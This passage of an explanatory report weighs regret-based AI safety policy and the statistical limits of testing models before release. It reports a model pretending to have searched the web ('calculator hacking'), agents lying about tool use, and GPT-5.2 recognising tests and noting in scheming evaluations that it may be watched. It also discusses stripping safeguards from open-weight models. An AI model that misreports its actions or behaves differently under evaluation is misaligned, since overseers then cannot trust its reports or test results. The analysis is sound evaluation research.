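| Also advances capability, learning grows with total computing power | 59.22 | 36.18 | 5.90 |

In the ten states where safety work does not advance capability, not knowing the state barely worsens the result. Gan finds a regret of at most 0.28 points across all budgets and all assumptions about what happens after the period. Productivity changes how much good a split does but has little effect on which split within the budget is best.

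When safety work also advances capability, the same split causes less delay and harms customers less. A regulator who knew this would put more into safety. The fixed split cannot, because it has to stay within the budget even if safety work does not advance capability. Learning whether safety work advances capability would cut the worst regret from 5.90 points to zero, while learning whether safety work is weak would not reduce it.

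The recommended pace depends on whether customers can use the computing power that capability research frees when it finishes. If they can use it at once, they lose a lot when research finishes late, so the chosen split does not slow research. If they can use none of it, the chosen split cuts research to 41%, which delays progress by about a month, and the worst regret is 4.86 points.

Current spending may also favour slowing down. If customers can use all the computing power freed by cutting research, such cuts become the cheaper way to fund safety once research takes more than 64% of the total. Gan calculates from Anthropic's accounts that at least 73% of its spending on computing in the first half of 2026 went to uses other than serving paying customers. That figure includes free users and internal use, so research's share could be below 64%.

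### Low regret with a high risk of catastrophe

With the chosen split, catastrophe is more likely than not in ten of the 13 states. In one of them, the probability of catastrophe is 99.25% but the regret is zero, because no other available split does better within the limits. Low regret here means only that the regulator has chosen well from the allowed options.

A larger service budget lowers the risk and raises the regret.

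| Service budget | Lowest catastrophe probability in the baseline state | Worst regret over the 13 states |
|---|---|---|
| 11.5% | 57.7% | 5.90 points |
| 34.5% | 40.8% | 6.52 points |
| 69.1% | 27.9% | 7.78 points |

If a safety target capped regret at 6 points, the first budget would pass and the other two would fail, although they prevent far more catastrophes. This happens because each budget's regret is measured against its own benchmark. If the benchmark were the best split under the largest budget, the smallest budget's split would have a regret of about 30 points in the baseline state alone.

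The regulator also cannot choose to stop, since every split must complete the period within 30 months. If the regulator could choose never to build such AI, and that choice carried no risk of catastrophe, a split's regret in each state would equal its probability of catastrophe in that state. The chosen split's worst regret would then be 99.25 points instead of 5.90.

Gan states that the 0.28 figure measures the loss from ignorance only among the splits on the grid. A split off the grid could beat them by more than that. Timing alone makes a larger difference. When the company can vary the split as capability grows and spends most heavily on safety early, the probability in the baseline state falls to about 51%, almost 7 points lower than with the best constant split.

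The 13 states also share many assumptions, including the underlying danger at each level of capability, the returns to extra safety computing and the value of services. Gan describes the numbers as results of a conditional scenario, not estimates of the probability of catastrophe. The model has one company, represents its rival only as a deadline, and assumes that regulation does not affect how much computing power the company buys.

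Gan also warns that measuring regret in percentage points makes differences look small when the probability of catastrophe is near 100%. In the state where the most danger continues, the chosen split raises the chance of avoiding catastrophe from about 0.02% to 0.75%. This is a large relative improvement, but it changes regret by less than one percentage point. The splits could rank differently if regret were measured in H instead.

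### Emissions policy under 100 climate models

Climate researchers have used minimax regret on a similar problem with more states. In *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions*, Rennels, Errickson and colleagues (2026) combined published assumptions about economic growth, the climate, the cost of cutting emissions and the damage from warming into 100 models. They treated each model as one state of the world and found the emissions path that would be best if that model were true. They then scored all 100 of these policies in all 100 states.

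The policies with the smallest maximum regret and the smallest average regret both eliminate net carbon dioxide emissions by 2050. When Rennels and colleagues instead gave every model equal probability and maximised expected welfare, the resulting policy takes nearly thirty years longer.

Emitting too much causes more regret than emitting too little. Overshooting the best level by 500 billion tonnes of carbon causes about four times as much average regret as undershooting it by the same amount, and about fifteen times as much maximum regret. The highest regrets come from models in which warming permanently slows economic growth. Economists disagree about whether it does, and the decision to include those models has a large effect on the recommended speed.

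The recommended pace also depends on the menu of policies being compared. Average regret and expected welfare rank the policies on a single menu identically if the weights and the welfare scale are the same, so aversion to regret alone cannot explain the thirty-year gap between those two policies. One difference is that the researchers optimised the expected-welfare policy separately, so it was not among the 100 candidates. Each candidate was designed as the best response to a single model, not as a compromise between models. Gan's grid includes compromises, but only constant ones.

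Rennels and colleagues work in the tradition of robust decision making, which Robert Lempert and colleagues at the RAND Corporation developed for problems where experts cannot agree on probabilities. Analysts have used it to plan water supplies, energy systems and flood protection. They test each policy in many possible futures and keep the results separate to see which assumptions make a policy fail. Minimax regret is one way to rank the policies afterwards.

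The same approach suits Gan's results, because regret and danger are highest in different states. Regret is high where safety work advances capability, whereas catastrophe is most likely where safety research is weak or danger persists. A regulator who saw only the worst regret would study how safety work advances capability and might neglect weak safety research and persistent danger.

### Advice to choose "low-regret" policies

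Policy advisers often call a measure "low-regret" when it is cheap and would be useful even if the feared danger never appeared. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, applies this kind of test in its 2026 report on pacing automated AI research. The report recommends 23 measures that it considers to have "minimal downside if the risks turn out to be low", including a budget of at least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that evaluates AI models.

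This is sensible advice about preparation, but it is not a regret calculation. It is based mainly on how much is lost by taking a measure if the danger is small, and not on how far the measure falls short of the best alternative if the danger is large. In the earlier release example, a test based only on the benign state would favour full release, the most dangerous option.

IFP's measures are much safer than that, because most of them give the government information or make it easier to slow development later. Whether their maximum regret is low depends on how much less harm they would prevent in a severe state than stronger measures, such as slowing development now. An $84 million budget would cause little regret if AI research proves safe, but the regret could be enormous if it doesn't, because the government might have needed to do much more.

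## What can be verified before a model is released?

Whatever quantity a safety target limits, someone has to show before release that the model stays within the limit. Tests can give some support to a claim about average failure rates, but they are much weaker evidence about the worst case. Regret is also hard to test because it depends partly on events that never take place.

### Counting failures

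Suppose a model fails on each use with probability p, and a tester runs n independent trials without a failure. The chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)ⁿ. With 95% confidence, the tester can rule out any p that would make a clean run less than 5% likely. The boundary is

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n.

Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Clean trials | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures in a billion uses, at the bound |
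|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 100,000 | 3 in 100,000 | 30,000 |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 1,000 |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion | 1 |

A model that handles 100 million requests a day reaches a billion uses in ten days. One failure in a test of n trials raises the 95% upper bound on the failure rate from about 3/n to about 4.7/n, so the tester needs 4.7 million trials, instead of three million, to claim a rate below one in a million. Running three million short questions is practical, but if each trial is an agent task that takes an hour, 342 copies would have to run for a year, and someone would have to check the results.

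Checking a cap on expected harm also requires an estimate of the average harm per failure, which comes from scenario models like SaferAI's rather than from tests of the AI system.

Engineers ran into this limit decades ago with aircraft software. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a computer with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a 10-hour flight. It would fail about once in 10 billion hours, so ten copies running side by side would take about 114,000 years to produce one failure. Fixing bugs during testing and extrapolating the improvement hardly helps. For one experimental program, the trend implied that programmers would have to remove 23 bugs and finding the last one would take 340,000 years.

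Butler and Finelli allow an exception for slow systems that engineers can test quickly. If a system receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing would be enough. A public chatbot receives inputs too often to qualify, but a model that advises a government agency once a month might, if anyone could judge each answer in a tenth of a second.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, put the problem in terms of belief. If a tester starts with no opinion about a system and it runs for t₀ hours without failing, the probability that it survives another t hours is

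t₀ / (t₀ + t).

After 1,000 hours without a failure, there is an even chance of a failure in the next 1,000. A good record with earlier products adds only limited assurance. By the same kind of reasoning, if ten products in a row have succeeded, the eleventh has an 11 in 12 chance of success, which is far too low when failure could be catastrophic.

Faster computers have since made much larger tests possible. As Littlewood and Strigini noted in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), the main doubt is then whether the test set-up and the method of marking answers are sound. AI developers often use another model to mark the answers. If that model detects only half of the failures, the upper bound on the failure rate doubles from 3/n to 6/n. Littlewood and Strigini also denied setting a fixed numerical limit on what testing can establish. They said the limit depends on the system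 and on what else people know about it.

### Using what is known before the test

Conservative Bayesian inference lets a tester use prior evidence without specifying a full prior distribution. The tester states only a partial belief, such as "I am 90% confident that the system meets its engineering goal". All the prior distributions that fit this belief form an ambiguity set. The method then uses the worst case in that set, which is the prior that gives the least confidence in the claim after testing.

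If a system that meets its goal would almost never fail during the test, the lowest confidence after n clean trials is about

θ / [θ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ],

where θ is the prior confidence in the goal and p is the failure rate to be ruled out. To reach 95% confidence in a rate below one in a million, a tester with θ = 90% needs about 750,000 clean trials instead of 3 million. One with θ = 10% needs about 5.1 million.

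*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) applies the conservative method to self-driving cars. To show with 95% confidence that a car kills no more people per mile than human drivers do, classical statistics requires 275 million miles without a death. The conservative method requires 69 million if the assessor was already 90% confident that the car was a hundred times safer than people, and 476 million if only 10% confident. No amount of driving supports a claim that the car is more than a hundred times safer, because the assessor stated no belief about any higher level of safety.

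They also warn that a prior chosen to be cautious about one quantity can be too optimistic about another. A developer who has shown with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below some limit therefore still needs to calculate the expected failure rate separately.

The hard part for AI is justifying θ. A car maker can point to a simple emergency braking system that engineers have checked by conventional means. Language model developers have fewer such components, and a θ based on optimism would reduce the number of trials required as much as one based on evidence.

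### Predicting failures too rare to see

A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so the same request can get a refusal one time and a dangerous answer the next. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to five open models. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests when they took only its most likely answer to each, but gave at least one harmful answer to 74% when they sampled 10,000 answers per request. More sampling also changed which models looked safest.

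Sampling 10,000 answers to every request takes a lot of compute, so Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. They alter the model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, sample from the altered model, and correct for the change. Suppose the original model gives a certain harmful answer once in 10,000 tries and the altered one gives it half the time. Each appearance then counts as 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002 of a failure. If the answer appears 250 times in 500 samples, the estimate is 250 × 0.0002 / 500, or one in 10,000, which matches the original model's rate.

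The method matched brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It works well only if the altered model fails in the same ways as the original, and whoever runs it needs access to the model's internals.

Another approach uses the most dangerous requests in a test to predict how dangerous the worst requests would be from a larger number of users. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate the probability that each test request produces the unwanted behaviour, then look at how the highest of these probabilities grows with the number of requests. They find that if Q(n) is the probability level that one request in n exceeds, then −log Q(n) shrinks by a roughly constant factor each time n grows tenfold.

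Suppose Q, the chance that a request elicits the harmful output, is one in a million (10⁻⁶) for the top 1 in 100 requests and one in 10,000 (10⁻⁴) for the top 1 in 1,000. The exponent has shrunk from 6 to 4, or by a third. If it shrinks by a third again with each further tenfold increase in requests, it will be about 1.8 at 100,000 requests, and the worst of them should succeed about 1.7% of the time. A tester who saw no failure in 1,000 requests could therefore still predict this risk.

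When Jones, Tong and colleagues used 900 requests to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. That is accurate enough to flag a problem but too imprecise for a strict cap. The forecast also depends on which requests are in the sample, because it is based on a line fitted to only the ten riskiest test requests.

OpenAI has tested forecasts of model misbehaviour against what happened after release. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took real conversations with an earlier model, removed its last reply and had the new model write one instead. They counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour in the new replies to forecast the rate of each. For GPT-5.4 and two earlier models, most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the rates in actual use.

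The forecasts were most useful when behaviour changed. For GPT-5.4, the rate changed by at least half in 11 categories, and in 8 of these the forecasts had a smaller error than assuming the previous model's rate. Over all 20 categories, they did not beat that assumption on the measure the researchers had chosen in advance.

The largest forecasting error was for "calculator hacking", where the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the test environment and the real one, which engineers may be able to remove. Without those differences, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold.

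The researchers estimated that the smallest rate they could reliably detect was about 0.003%, the figure the rule of three gives for 100,000 conversations. At 100 million requests a day, a new kind of misbehaviour just below that rate would occur nearly 3,000 times a day.

### Searching for the worst case

Developers look for worst cases by red-teaming, which means hiring people or running programs to attack the model. If the attackers try a set of attacks T, they learn

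max over T of the harm found ≤ max over all attacks of the harm possible.

Red-teaming gives only a lower bound on the worst harm a model can cause, because the worst attack may not be among those tested. It can therefore show that a model exceeds a worst-case limit, but a regulator who wants to verify that the model stays within the limit needs an upper bound.

Treating a failed search for attacks as a statistical sample gives a weak upper bound on how often attacks succeed. Suppose skilled testers spend 1,000 hours without finding a way past the safeguards. By the rule of three, people like them would succeed at most about three times per 1,000 hours. If the public then spends 10,000 hours a day trying, there could still be about 30 successes a day, or more if some of those people are better at it than the testers.

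Collman, Rogero and Brewer, in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, make the same criticism of tests for dangerous abilities. They reviewed five companies' safety frameworks and found that none properly allowed for a test that misses an ability the model has. The calculation is easy, but it is hard to find out how often a test misses. If a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that a model has a dangerous ability, and the test would miss it one time in ten, a clean result lowers the chance to 2.4%.

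Once a company publishes a model's weights, anyone can retrain the model and remove its safeguards. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, August 2025) is a serious attempt by OpenAI to search for the worst case with its open-weight model gpt-oss. The researchers retrained gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and in hacking, and tested the results. The retrained versions did worse than o3, an OpenAI model that was itself below the company's "High" danger level in both fields. Compared with other open models, gpt-oss might slightly increase biological capabilities, but it did not substantially advance what was already available.

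OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that an internal safety group reviewed the tests and agreed that the larger model did not reach the High capability threshold. On most of the biology tests, at least one existing open model scored about as well. These findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

The study is good evidence about attackers whose methods were no better than OpenAI's that month, which probably included nearly everyone. But OpenAI cannot recall the weights, so the conclusion also has to hold against people who use later training methods and tools. The tests measured what the model could do, and estimating the largest possible harm from those results requires judgement. The comparison with other open models supports only a claim about marginal risk.

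Restricting what a system can reach gives a firmer upper bound on harm. If a bank's software stops an AI agent from paying out more than £1,000 a day, losses from its payments cannot exceed that amount, whatever the model does. An inspector can check the limit without understanding the model. But as Littlewood and Strigini point out, even a formal proof that the limit holds applies to a description of the system, and the description may be wrong. No such limit exists for the harm from dangerous information, because that harm happens after the answer has left the system.

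### Bounding regret without seeing the alternative

A developer who releases a model never sees what would have happened if they had withheld it. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes a small version of this problem. If a car's safety monitor brakes and nothing bad happens, the safe outcome doesn't prove that braking was necessary. Engineers have to reconstruct what would have happened otherwise, including how other drivers would have reacted, and the answer depends on their simulation. The same question arises when a filter blocks a suspicious request to a language model, but engineers can't use physics to help answer it.

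A developer can still bound regret if it can bound each loss. Suppose deploying a model loses between 2 and 9, and withholding it loses between 4 and 6. Deploying looks worst if its loss is 9 and withholding would have lost only 4, so its regret is at most 5. Withholding looks worst if it loses 6 and deploying would have lost 2, so its regret is at most 4. In general,

regret of a ≤ highest loss of a − smallest loss that any other action might have,

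or zero if that is negative.

These bounds assume that the two losses can take any combination of values, but the losses often share a cause. If hospitals and companies have secured their computers badly, deploying might lose 9, but withholding would still lose 6 because criminals would use other models. If their security is good, deploying might lose 2 and withholding 4. If the losses always move together in this way, the regret of deploying is at most 9 − 6 = 3, and the regret of withholding is at most 4 − 2 = 2. Both options then pass a regret cap of 3, although neither passes under the earlier bounds.

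The developer therefore gains more from measuring the difference between two options than from measuring each separately. It also has to study all the serious alternatives, because a vague estimate of one option makes the others look worse, even if that option is poor. If someone proposes a staged release and can say only that its loss would be between 1 and 8, the regret bound for deploying rises from 5 to 8 and the bound for withholding rises from 4 to 5.

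Randomised trials can directly measure the difference in loss between deploying a model and withholding it. Suppose 200 hospitals want a diagnostic model and the developer gives it to 100 of them, chosen at random. Anything that affects both groups equally cancels out. If the estimated loss is 0.5 lower with deployment than without it, with a margin of error of 1, then the regret is at most 0.5 for deploying and 1.5 for withholding, at the trial's level of confidence. Four times as many hospitals would halve the margin of error.

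A trial that compares hospitals with and without the model works for frequent effects that stay within each group. If a criminal uses the model to attack a hospital that doesn't have it, the damage is counted in the comparison group and makes the model look safer than it is. A trial of 200 hospitals also gives no useful information about a disaster that happens once in a million uses.

In a staged release, users still waiting can serve as a comparison group, provided the developer chooses the order at random, because early volunteers may be more careful than other users. Salako and Muhammad describe a method that ties each stage of a vehicle's release to a conservative estimate of the chance that it will have no failures over a limited period ahead, so that exposure stays small while evidence builds up.

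However, staging does not in itself make a failure less likely. By the formula above, a model with a million clean trials has a 50% chance of completing its next million uses without a failure. If it does, it has a 50% chance of completing the following two million without one. The chance of no failure in either stage is 25%, the same as if the model were released for all three million uses at once. Staging helps because the developer can stop after the first failure, so it helps much less if that failure could be catastrophic or the release cannot be reversed.

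A developer can also narrow the interval by giving the same conversation to the new model and the current one and comparing their replies, as OpenAI's replay method allows. If the benchmark is to keep the current model, this shows the developer both options for that reply, but not what the user would have done next, which is where most of the harm or benefit occurs.

### When the test stops resembling use

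All of this evidence is about one model under test conditions, and both the model and the conditions change. Zhao and colleagues calculated how much a car's driving record counts after an update. Suppose the old version has driven the required 69 million miles without a death. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, it needs no further testing. If the assessor is 99% certain, the new version must drive about 19 million more miles without a death. At 80%, it must drive 170 million, more than twice as many as the old version drove. That certainty has to rest on a comparison of the two versions, which is less direct evidence than the old version's record. Most AI developers would find it hard to defend 99% certainty that an updated model is no worse.

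The way people use a model also changes while the model stays the same. For the typical category of misbehaviour, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues found that rates varied more while a single model was in service than between one model and the next, although OpenAI's changes to the model's standing instructions may explain part of this. The earlier bound on how much more common an input can become gives some protection against such drift, but it requires accepting a much higher failure rate.

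The rule of three assumes that future requests resemble a random draw from the tested ones, and the forecasts of Jones, Tong and colleagues assume that people do not adapt to the model's answers. Attackers violate both assumptions because they change their inputs on purpose. Angell and colleagues found that even rewording a request with no intent to attack could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

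A model may also behave differently when it detects a test. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify records of its own behaviour as tests or real use. It labelled as tests 98.9–100% of the records from conventional tests and 5.4% of those from real use. In tests designed to elicit scheming, GPT-5.2 mentioned in its written reasoning that it might be under evaluation about 27% of the time.

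If a model behaves well only when it recognises a test, the number of trials overstates the evidence. Suppose a developer runs 3 million clean trials and the model recognises 99% of them as tests. Only the other 30,000 are informative about ordinary use, so the bound rises from one in a million to one in 10,000. Replayed conversations are a promising remedy, since GPT-5.2 classified only 5.1% of them as tests. They are harder to produce for agents, which act on files and websites that change. For coding agents inside OpenAI, researchers had another model imitate the responses of such outside systems. When that model had access to the original code and past responses, a GPT-5.4 judge could not tell the simulated sessions from real ones.

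### Putting the evidence together

No single test covers all these gaps, so developers in other dangerous industries combine their evidence in a safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into four parts: the objective, the argument that the system meets it, the evidence for each step, and the scope within which the argument holds. The developer has to assume the system is unsafe until the argument shows otherwise.

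In one sample safety case, the objective is a probability below one in 10 million per year of an event that kills at least 1,000 people. Nobody could test this directly, since it would take about 30 million years without such an event. The case is instead based on the claim that the model is unable to cause a catastrophe. Experts identify abilities that a catastrophe would require, and tests then have to show that the model lacks them. The case allows for a year of improvements in how people use the model, after which the developer must write a new one.

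Even a small doubt about the argument can outweigh the risk estimate it produces. Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 1% chance that the experts missed a route to catastrophe, and that the yearly risk would be one in 1,000 if they did. That possibility alone adds a yearly risk of one in 100,000, 100 times the limit. Even if everything else carried no risk, the developer would have to make the reviewer 99.99% confident in the argument to meet the objective.

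Statistical tests can form one part of a safety case. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) includes conservative Bayesian inference to combine road tests with earlier confidence in a vehicle. Another part of the case must justify that earlier confidence with separate evidence, or the developer counts the same tests twice. According to Littlewood and Strigini, adding a failure-free test to a good development record makes a system more credible, but not by the several orders of magnitude that the strictest limits require.

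Critics say safety cases can create false assurance because they are hard to write well and to review. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases are effective, although most people who work with them believe they are. A written argument at least gives reviewers specific steps to challenge.

### What an outside reviewer can check

A reviewer can recalculate the statistics, rerun a sample of the tests and try new attacks. One successful attack refutes a claim that the safeguards always hold. The reviewer can also look for missing scenarios, which is worth doing because Ziosi and colleagues found that most organisations do not list possible misuses systematically.

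The reviewer needs records of how a safety monitor failed as well as how often. A monitor can fail by raising a false alarm or by missing a real danger, and some logs don't distinguish the two. Salako and Muhammad show that such logs can lead an assessor to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when the assessor tries to use them cautiously.

Companies rarely share users' private conversations, but public ones can partly replace them. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) repeated OpenAI's replay method with about 100,000 conversations that people had agreed to publish in 2023 and 2024. The estimates were within about a factor of three of the real rates on average. Companies usually hide models' private reasoning from outsiders. When it was hidden from the grader too, the estimates were only slightly worse overall, but much worse for cases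 where a model concealed its uncertainty.

The public data worked badly for agentic misbehaviour, such as lying about tool use. Errors were about 37 times larger than in the other categories because the old conversations contain little agentic work. An outsider checking an agent therefore still depends on the company for realistic tasks.

Reviewers can also require a company to commit to its forecasts and measurement method before release, then apply the same method to real use. Comparing the results with the forecasts comes too late to prevent harm from that model, but the record helps reviewers decide how far to trust the next forecast. OpenAI discovered its 21-fold error on calculator hacking by making this comparison.
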